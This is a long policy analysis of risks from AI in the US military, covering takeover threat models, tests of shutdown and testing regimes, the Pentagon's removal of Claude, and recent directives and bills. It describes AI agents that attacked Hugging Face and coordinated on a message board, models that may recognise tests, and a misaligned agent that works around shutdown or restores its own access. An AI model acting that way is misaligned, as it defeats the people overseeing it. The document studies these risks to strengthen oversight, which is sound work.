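Some researchers think the military's choices make little difference to the worst outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more capable than people would find some way to defeat them, quite possibly one that nobody had thought of. If they are right, keeping AI away from missiles would block only one of the many ways it could defeat people.

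Experts' views on whether an AI would use military means against people depend on how powerful they expect AI to become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects the first country with superintelligent AI to dominate all the others. Its members think such an AI could develop new weapons of mass destruction, disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and automate drone factories. The second broadly agrees about the AI's abilities but expects it to escape control, which could end in human extinction. The third expects AI to replace much human labour without making any military leap of this kind. If the third camp is right, a misaligned AI would always depend on weapons that people had built for it.

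Other writers give military systems a larger role. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), argue that an AI with rivals would have reason to seek military power, and that its development could merge with national defence. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an arms race with China leads the United States to build a vast robot economy and military under AI direction. The AI eventually kills most people with engineered diseases and uses drones against the survivors. The scenario partly supports both sides of the dispute. The diseases do most of the killing, so the AI might not have needed an army for that, but the arms race had led governments to hand over the factories and machines that made the AI so hard to stop.

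For a less capable AI, the physical work would be the main obstacle. Kempkey and colleagues similarly argue that terrorists can get help with planning from AI but still face major barriers to carrying out an attack. An AI acting alone would have to hire or deceive people, buy materials and do all this without raising suspicion. If it could reach a loaded launcher over a network, the armed forces would already have done most of the physical work.

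Specifying the AI's ability makes the two views easier to compare. The chances below are invented and assume that the AI is trying to kill many people.

| What the AI can do | Chance of success without military means | With military means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often fails at long tasks | 0.01% | 1% | About 1 point |
| Hacks and plans as well as expert teams, but can't make its own weapons | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
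| Designs weapons and runs factories without people | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

Military access makes the most difference for an AI in the middle row. An AI in the top row would probably bungle the attack even with weapons, although its mistakes could still kill people. An AI in the bottom row would hardly need military access, though existing weapons might spare it months of building its own, during which people could discover what it was doing.

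Existing models may be approaching the middle row, at least in hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run. No human defenders opposed them. This is poor evidence that a model could plan a military attack, and no evidence that it could run a drone factory.

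How much the Pentagon's choices matter also depends on how long AI stays at that middle level. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human direction in 2027 or 2028. Some researchers think this would compress several years of progress into one. If so, AI might pass through the middle level quickly, and keeping it away from weapons would protect people for only a short time. With slower progress, the middle level could last for decades. The case for keeping AI away from weapons is therefore strongest if AI advances slowly, even though people who expect rapid progress tend to be the most alarmed about AI in general.

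An AI that wanted money or computing power might also prefer to avoid the armed forces. A poorly protected company has both and is less likely to respond with armed force. Hugging Face and a public software library, for example, were easier targets than a missile base. This applies mainly to an AI that starts outside the military. One that the Pentagon has installed in a headquarters already has access there and would have to break in elsewhere.

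### No single system in charge

A common objection is that no AI could command the US armed forces, because they don't have a single system to take over. *Are We Building 'The Entity'?*, a Military.com article named after the AI villain in a *Mission: Impossible* film, finds no evidence of a unified AI system that controls American military operations. It describes the existing AI systems as fragmented and built for particular missions. The software that predicts parts shortages, for example, can't fire a Patriot missile.

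Having many separate military systems protects the country from an AI takeover of the whole military much better than it protects any particular city from an attack. Suppose an AI would need to control ten separate systems to take over, and has a 30% chance with each. If the chances are independent, it would get all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. But an AI that needed only one of the ten, perhaps to launch a few hundred drones at a city, would succeed 97% of the time.

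The Pentagon plans to connect these systems through Maven, Agent Network and other programs. This is the usual reply to the objection, but it is only a partial answer, because new weapons arrive so slowly that headquarters software will probably be connected long before most weapons are. An AI that gained control of the connected systems could mislead many commanders, but would still depend on people to do much of the firing.

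AI systems may be able to coordinate even if nobody connects them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had many different tasks and were supposed to work alone, but they soon divided the work among themselves. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments made on their message board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had taken on work that could be traced back to that agent. In AISI's incident, one agent also left public messages for others attempting the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

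The agents on the message board had unusually good conditions for cooperation because they shared OpenAI's infrastructure and nearly all were trying to pass the same test. Copies of a model in a missile battery and a supply depot would have less in common and fewer ways to exchange messages. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of its four cases.

A common-mode failure could happen without any messages. If all ten systems in the example ran the same model, and whatever let the AI take over one also let it take over the others, its chance of taking over all ten would rise from one in 170,000 to 30%. Its chance of taking over at least one would fall from 97% to 30%.

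Separate systems can also do harm together when none of them is in charge. Military.com's article presents a single AI commander as less of a concern than many systems that shape decisions faster than people can supervise them. Kempkey and colleagues think that interactions among different AI systems and people make failures harder to predict. For example, a supply model might forecast that a base will run short of missiles in ten days. A planning agent might then move an attack to before the shortage, and a targeting agent might meet the earlier date by adding targets that analysts have not finished checking. Each system would have worked as intended, so an officer who examined any one of them would find nothing wrong.

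## Whether people could notice a fault and withdraw the system

Suppose an AI system in a headquarters has a fault that could get people killed. Testers may find the fault before the system enters use, or staff may notice it later. Someone with the authority then has to switch the system off, and the headquarters has to work without it. If the headquarters can't, its commander will soon be under pressure to switch the system back on.

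### Testing a model that keeps changing

An artillery computer does one kind of calculation, so testers can list its inputs, such as range, wind and type of shell, and compare its answers with printed firing tables. When engineers update the program, they know which lines they changed and can test those most closely. A frontier model is harder to test because nobody can list everything that staff will ask it to do. Retraining it also changes a vast set of numbers at once, so even the developer can't predict which answers will differ.

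If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a common statistical rule lets testers be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A team that could judge 100 answers a day would need 30 days to do this for one task, and the January strategy allows only 30 days between a model's public release and its delivery to users. For 50 tasks, the same team would need about four years, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then.

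Evaluators can run thousands of automatically marked tests in an afternoon. Thirty days is enough to run these, try known attacks and let a few users experiment with the model. It leaves little time for a field exercise or for finding faults that appear only after weeks of use. The rule also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in service, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a simulation.

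A new version of a model can be as accurate as the old one but make different mistakes, so staff may no longer know when to distrust it. Suppose each version fails 10 of the same 1,000 test cases, but not the same 10. Staff who had learned to double-check the old version's map coordinates would keep checking coordinates, and might miss the new version's mistakes with unit names.

For these reasons, testing has to continue after delivery. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) treats continuous monitoring as a phase of an AI system's life, alongside design, development and deployment. It notes that some agencies buy AI as a service, with the vendor continually supplying outputs, and that a model's performance may degrade over time. The Pentagon had no policy requiring officials to record what they learned from buying AI, including which testing terms to put in a contract, but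 it agreed to write such a policy.

### Fewer independent testers

Project teams test their own systems, but they want those systems to succeed. Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983 as an independent check. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink. Its civilian posts fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a lower starting total in its breakdown by unit.

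| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had therefore lost either half or nearly two-thirds of its posts, depending on the starting figure. The cyber team, which matters for the kinds of intrusion an AI agent might attempt, had almost recovered, but the land weapons team had not. Hegseth also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, according to Military Times.

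The number of weapon programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of this drop is harmless, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. But DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route designed to skip some of the usual steps. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services might use that route to avoid legally required tests.

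Hegseth wrote that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Independent tests take time, and soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that works. There is no known case of the cuts letting a faulty weapon through, but this is weak reassurance because fewer testers would also find fewer faults. DOT&E was due to give Congress its own account of the effects within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but had not done so by May.

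### Watching systems in use

Little public evidence exists on how the Pentagon monitors AI after delivery. The best comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including its five armed services, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. These projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026.

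GAO compared the projects with the Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets, which date from a 2021 memorandum and cover topics such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ reported that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are not a binding department instruction.

| Question to the official for each project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the team identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
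| Do the project's requirements align with the tenets? | Four said no |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three "don't know" |

The first answer may not be a bad sign, because a team that has identified a risk may be safer than one that hasn't looked for any. It is more worrying that the three officials didn't know about monitoring, since an unwatched system could go wrong for months before anyone noticed. But some of the projects were at an early stage and may not have had monitoring plans yet.

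Ten projects are also too few to describe the whole department. GAO did not choose them at random, and it warns that the results can't be generalised. Even in a random sample, three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Officials were also describing their own projects. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025. That was before both GenAI.mil and the January strategy, so the survey can't measure the effect of either.

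The obstacles officials described are more informative than the counts. In one response, the Marine Corps noted that responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified networks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Air Force complained that vendors revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms. Without that information, an outside tester can learn a lot from a model's behaviour but may struggle to tell whether a strange answer is an isolated mistake or part of a larger problem.

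The Responsible AI Working Council's job was to share such problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had difficulties in those months that collaboration could have eased. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and to address staffing in the division that supports this work, where three of ten posts were filled, but it had done neither by 22 October.

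The CDAO, which houses that division, used to report directly to the deputy secretary. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also receives monthly progress reports on the Pace-Setting Projects. An official responsible for both speed and safety can resolve conflicts between them quickly, but may rarely choose to delay a project for safety.

Even a fully staffed office would find rare faults slowly. If a model produced 10,000 intelligence summaries a day and left something vital out of one in 2,000, it would produce five bad summaries a day. Analysts who compared a random 1% of all the summaries with the original reports would find a bad one about every 20 days, by which time staff would have received around 100 bad ones. Checking only the summaries that lead to an attack would work much better, because there are fewer of them and the errors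 matter more.

### The decision to stop

An officer who notices something odd will rarely have proof that the system is dangerous. The choice depends on the cost of stopping as well as the strength of the suspicion. It makes sense to stop if

*chance that the fault is real × harm if the system keeps running > cost of stopping*

If the harm from a fault is rated at 100 and the disruption from stopping the system at 5, a 5% suspicion of a fault is enough to justify stopping it. If the unit has come to rely on the system and the disruption would be 60, the officer should wait until the suspicion reaches 60%. An odd result that would have led the officer to stop the system in its first month may then have no effect in its third year, even though everyone is acting sensibly. The officer's own incentives can raise the threshold further, because the disruption is certain and people will blame whoever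 caused it, while the harm may never happen.

Lost skill is one reason a system can be hard to withdraw. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the results are discouraging for headquarters work because almost all of that work is thinking.

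The staff who could do the work without AI may also have left. About 110,000 civilians left the Pentagon within a year of Hegseth's arrival, and it hired about 30,000, a net loss of just over 10%, according to Defense One (2026). AI can make those departures harder to reverse, although it did not cause most of them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has described using AI to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune. If all of the roughly 1,400 required reports took 200 hours each, they would occupy about 135 full-time staff, compared with fewer than four at five hours each. If the AI were then withdrawn, a manager who had moved the other 131 to new work could not quickly get them back.

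Targeting can tolerate less delay than reports to Congress, and withdrawing AI could leave just as large a staffing gap there. The Army's 20-person Maven cell matched the output of a 2003 cell of about 2,000 people. If it had to work at the 2003 cell's pace per person, it would produce about 1% of that output.

An enemy would try to exploit the gap left by a shutdown. During an air campaign, a day without targeting software could give the enemy time to move its launchers. An enemy who knew that American commanders would stop a suspect system might also plant false evidence of a fault. Commanders therefore have good reason to keep a shutdown secret and to demand some evidence before ordering one, but both precautions also make a faulty system more likely to stay in use.

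A partial shutdown can be much less disruptive than a full one. If analysts suspect an agent that plans supply routes, a commander could withdraw its permission to issue orders but let it keep suggesting routes, which people would check against a map. This works when the danger comes from what the agent can do on its own, but it is less useful against a system that harms people by giving bad advice.

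### How long it took to remove Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to withdraw Anthropic's Claude, a frontier model, from its networks during a war. The reason was a dispute over who could decide what the model was used for, not a malfunction.

By September 2025 the Pentagon was insisting that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms. Most of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises an appeals court's opinion.

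| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 28 February | The air campaign against Iran begins |
| 3 March | Hegseth determines that Claude is a supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Claude's removal within 180 days |
| 27 August | A California court strikes down one of two designations |
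| 2 September | The 180 days end |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government asks the court to refuse |

The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government had normally reserved it for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

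Michael defended it on CNBC on 20 November, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is what much of the Pentagon's supply chain does. A missile maker that built its design process around Claude could find that the terms forbade its main business. Michael's list is broader than the two limits Anthropic says it kept. He may have meant earlier terms, or the two sides may disagree about what those two limits covered.

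The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Congress and an elected president decide what the armed forces may do, and letting an unelected company limit the use of its models would give it a veto over lawful operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. On that view, the limit on such weapons resembled a manufacturer's warning about what a product can safely do. The surveillance limit is harder to defend on those grounds, because the models might be too effective at surveillance.

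The courts considered a narrower question, whether Hegseth had the legal power to exclude the company. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which she called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges ruled 2–1 that their law could apply to a supplier with no hostile intent (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). They found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps before the designation, but that this had not changed the outcome.

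Anthropic objects that the majority interpreted a law against hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any contractor. By 20 November, the Washington court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won against one designation, and the Pentagon can still enforce the other.

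The removal went slowly. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations against Iran after talks with Anthropic had collapsed. The chief information officer wanted the model removed "as soon as practical" but allowed up to 180 days. Mondaq gives the final deadline as 30 September, four weeks after that period ended. On 20 November, 259 days after the order, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or the supply chain, which doesn't rule out other uses.

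Contractors had to find where they used Claude before they could remove it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to trace both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. A radar maker might not know that a supplier's programming tool runs on Claude. According to Mondaq, each contractor has to remove Claude only when a contracting officer gives written directions, so the order spread through the supply chain one contract at a time.

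The Pentagon had several advantages in this case that it might lack in an emergency. It chose when to act, Claude kept working while staff replaced it, and other vendors were eager to take over. A fault shared by several vendors' models would be much harder to escape. But the case is poor evidence of how fast the Pentagon could stop a dangerous model, because nobody tried to remove Claude in a day. Administrators could probably have cut off most users within hours by cancelling their access, and people often take as long as a deadline allows. The case is better evidence that, with a war on and no sign of immediate danger, officials preferred to keep a model they had formally called a security risk until they had a replacement.

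### Who should hold the switch

The Pentagon fears that a vendor could disable or alter a model during an operation. In the Washington case, it first claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, but later dropped the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited times when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those refusals.

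The fear is reasonable even for people who trust Anthropic. A vendor could use a remote switch in a contract dispute, or a hacker who broke into the vendor's systems could use it for an enemy. The obvious protection is to run a fixed copy of the model on the Pentagon's own computers, where the vendor can't access it.

That protection also removes a safeguard. AI companies discovered several of the 2026 incidents by searching records of their own models' work, and they could then restrict or retrain those models. A vendor that can't see a military copy can't search its records or repair it. If the company learned from civilian customers that the model was dangerous, it could only warn the Pentagon and rely on officials to act. Contract terms that require "any lawful use" make this harder if officials read them as forbidding the vendor to object.

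| Who can stop the model | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, remotely | Sees faults across many customers | May use the switch for its own ends, or lose it to a hacker |
| The unit that uses it | Can act at once | Has the most to lose from stopping |
| A central Pentagon office | Can stop every copy | May act too slowly, or stop sound copies in a battle |
| An automatic cut-off | Needs no human attention | An enemy may learn how to trigger it |

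Much of the conflict disappears if the Pentagon denies vendors an off switch but keeps a good one for itself. The vendor would have to warn the Pentagon of faults, and the Pentagon would have to respond within a set time. Each unit could stop its own copy without asking anyone, while a central office could stop every copy. To limit the damage an enemy could do with a false alarm, the central order might require two officers, as a nuclear launch does, though this would make the order less reliable, as it does for a launch.

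A switch also has to work without the model's cooperation. An instruction to shut down is only another input, and a misaligned agent might work around it. Revoking the agent's passwords or cutting its network connection or power is more reliable, as long as the agent doesn't manage those itself. An agent that runs a base's computer accounts, for example, might restore its own access. The cut-off would need separate equipment and an administrator whose account the agent cannot change.

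Weapons need more care because switching them off can be dangerous. A drone that loses power falls on whatever is beneath it, and a Patriot battery that shuts down during a missile attack leaves people undefended. Engineers have to decide in advance what each weapon should do when it is switched off, such as return to base, hold fire or hand control to a crew.

### What a real fallback requires

The US Navy has already had to bring back a manual skill it had given up. For centuries, sailors found their position by measuring the height of the sun and stars above the horizon with a sextant. GPS was easier and far more accurate, and the Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006. It restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy in 2015, partly because officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack satellite signals.

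Celestial navigation is a good fallback because it shares almost nothing with GPS. A navigator needs a sextant, an accurate clock, a printed almanac and a clear sky, and jamming can't interfere with star sightings. The Navy also has a program that saves time by doing the calculations, but a crew that can't work without it loses this fallback if the ship's computers fail. Similarly, if an office replaces one chatbot with another that needs the same network, a network failure would disable both.

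An independent backup helps only if the crew has practiced enough to use it in time. In August 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain believed they had lost steering near Singapore. They had in fact shifted control to another station by mistake, using a touch-screen system on which the Navy had trained them poorly. The ship had a backup steering position, but about three minutes after the alarm it collided with a tanker, and ten sailors died. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

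The Navy could revive celestial navigation fairly easily because it had stopped for only a few years. Officers who knew the method were still serving, and the almanacs were still in print. A headquarters that never had a manual method would need to devise one and write it down while some of its staff still knew enough to do so.

A fallback also doesn't have to perform as well as the system it replaces. A sextant usually fixes a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog. A headquarters that could handle 1,000 targets a day with AI might manage ten by hand. That loss is serious but bearable if the commander has already decided which kinds of target come first, such as launchers about to fire on a city, so that the staff don't spend the first day arguing about it.

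Working without the system for one day a month would take up about 5% of a unit's time. Those days should come without warning, because staff who know the date can finish the difficult work the day before. Staff should also practice switching the system back on and accurately entering the records they kept by hand. The commander would learn how much the unit can do without the system, and could then judge what it would lose in an early shutdown.

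## US policy on dependence and the dispute over speed

A commander could hold such practice days without asking Congress or the White House, but the main US rules on military AI don't require them. Those rules mostly concern which weapons may choose targets, who may switch off a model and how officials test it. In 2026 the administration rewrote several of the rules to speed up adoption, while members of both parties in Congress tried to turn some safeguards into law.

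### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. The judgment may also come long before an attack. For example, an officer exercises it when switching a Phalanx gun to automatic mode, not each time the gun fires.

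Even officials misread the directive. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong. In June 2026 a Pentagon official similarly told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Members of Congress who believe such statements may see no need to pass a rule requiring human authorisation, though none yet exists.

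The directive's requirements address all three chances in the risk product. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended, which makes a faulty one less likely to enter service. The weapon must keep to a set area, which restricts its means. People must also be able to intervene if it behaves in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The Congressional Research Service adds that a weapon whose behaviour changes through machine learning must be tested again. This retesting would become expensive if the weapon's model changed every month.

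Most weapons that select their own targets also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before fielding. The most important exemption covers weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. Phalanx and Patriot seem to fit that description. If so, weapons like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would not need the senior review, although they would still have to meet the testing rules. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

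Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Congress knows more, because a law passed in 2024 requires annual reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, added a flowchart for officials and set up a working group to guide programmes through the review. According to Breaking Defense, the revision imposed no major new limits. Supporters liked the clearer process because developers who can't tell what the rules require may avoid useful projects. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

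President Trump then ordered another revision within 90 days of 5 June 2026, or by 3 September. It isn't publicly clear whether Hegseth issued it, or what it changed if he did. An earlier law requires him to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so members of Congress may know. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the revision might radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, expected an update anyway and was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

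Horowitz's trust is reasonable up to a point, since no commander wants a weapon that attacks their own troops. But commanders can still misjudge how reliable a weapon is, as the Army did with the Patriot, so the directive requires evidence from tests.

### Advice falls outside the directive

The directive covers weapons, and the Maven Smart System is not a weapon. According to NOTUS, the directive does not cover the use of AI tools or set testing protocols for them. Software that ranks 1,000 targets for people to approve can therefore enter service without the senior review that an autonomous drone might need. Rules of engagement and the law of war still apply to every strike, but they govern the commander's decision more than the quality of the software that informs it.

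The military's targeting doctrine comes closer to filling this gap. Officials revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, people would move from in the loop to on the loop. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars and enemies' progress in AI may also require "completely autonomous systems".

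The same doctrine warns that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. It also tells forces to avoid depending excessively on AI output that no person checks, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of the Bloomberg report. This is some of the clearest official recognition that dependence is a danger. However, the warning doesn't specify how many targets each reviewer can handle or when a headquarters should stop using the software.

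When Bloomberg asked about the revision, an official said the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both statements could be true, because the chapter is about future systems.

### The June 2026 memorandum

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the revision of the directive. The memorandum sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it has four "pillars".

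| Pillar | What agencies must do | Likely effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Make the most advanced models widely available without delay | Gives AI more means |
| Adaptation | Use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and share it where possible | Reduces reliance on one vendor, but sharing can spread a fault |
| Assurance | Make sure AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | Makes misalignment less likely and stopping easier, if the tests are good |
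| Accountability | Hold commanders responsible, and avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Mainly discourages misuse |

The memorandum defines two terms that closely relate to parts of the risk. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability is the ability to watch what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A system could be controllable without being steerable. For example, if developers failed to train an agent to respect limits, administrators might still notice what it was doing and cut off its access.

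Neither definition includes a measurable standard. An office could call a model controllable if correcting it took up to a week, which might be fast enough for a supply forecast but not for a swarm. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to cover both malfunctions and attacks, but the term does not appear in its public orders. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may use it.

Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The order protects soldiers from a vendor that withdraws a model during an operation. But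 a company that fears losing its contracts may be slower to tell the Pentagon that its model is unsafe for a particular job.

Trump's main concern about dependence was that AI might become unavailable. His memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and calls for more suppliers. More suppliers would not help a headquarters that had to stop using AI altogether, and the memorandum's public text doesn't require agencies to keep a way of working without AI.

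Officials also have to develop better ways to test AI. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. A separate plan for computing power, due a month earlier, was to include an AI test range. Evaluators could use the range to watch agents operate in realistic military networks before connecting the agents to real networks. But the range depends on money from Congress, and a model may behave differently there if it detects that it is being tested.

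No single office is responsible for assurance as a whole. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director write the governance policy. The defence secretary, the intelligence director and the NSA director write the strategy for managing AI risk, after coordinating with three other departments. The president's science adviser shares responsibility for planning the test range. Splitting the work makes sense because each group has different expertise, and agency heads remain responsible for their own systems. But if a model passed the standard tests and then failed in a headquarters, each group could plausibly blame another. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division is too understaffed to take over the job.

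Experts disagree about how much the memorandum changed. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance, which had included a list of forbidden uses of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from governance to adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complains of "lip service" to constitutional rights.

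Two former officials take a more favourable view in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (Nguyen and Horowitz). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He reads its standard as requiring a system to be "severable the moment it goes wrong". That would be an excellent rule, but the public text provides only for corrective action "as needed". Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to enforce the rules on accountability, since it has treated executive power as unconstrained.

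### What Congress has passed and proposed

Both authors want Congress to put parts of the policy into law so that a later president could not cancel them with a new memorandum. Congress passes most such laws through the annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and a steering committee to study the most advanced future AI. These are steps towards better testing, but they don't stop any particular system from entering service.

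The bills for fiscal 2027 go further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft based mainly on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and its Republican majority accepted their text. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require the following of autonomous weapons and military AI:

- Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene and end its operation.
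- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- The people in charge must receive enough data to monitor it.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The draft would also write the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wants to ban. NOTUS criticises the text for not explaining what human judgment would look like. The list of required equipment partly addresses this criticism, because an operator can do more with live data and a working off switch, but it can't guarantee that the operator has time to use them.

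The target records could be especially useful for settling disputes like the one after the strike on the school in Minab, when officials disagreed about whether staff had trusted Maven too much or commanders had ignored warnings. Reliable records would include what the software recommended and which evidence it used.

The committee endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its aim was not to slow the military down. It also gave DOT&E, the independent test office, the job of checking that covered systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passed both the new duty and the cut, the office would be legally required to run these tests with few people left to do so.

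The House bill includes a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, and a framework for deploying new models faster (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). Both chambers want some form of incident reporting, so it is more likely than most provisions to become law.

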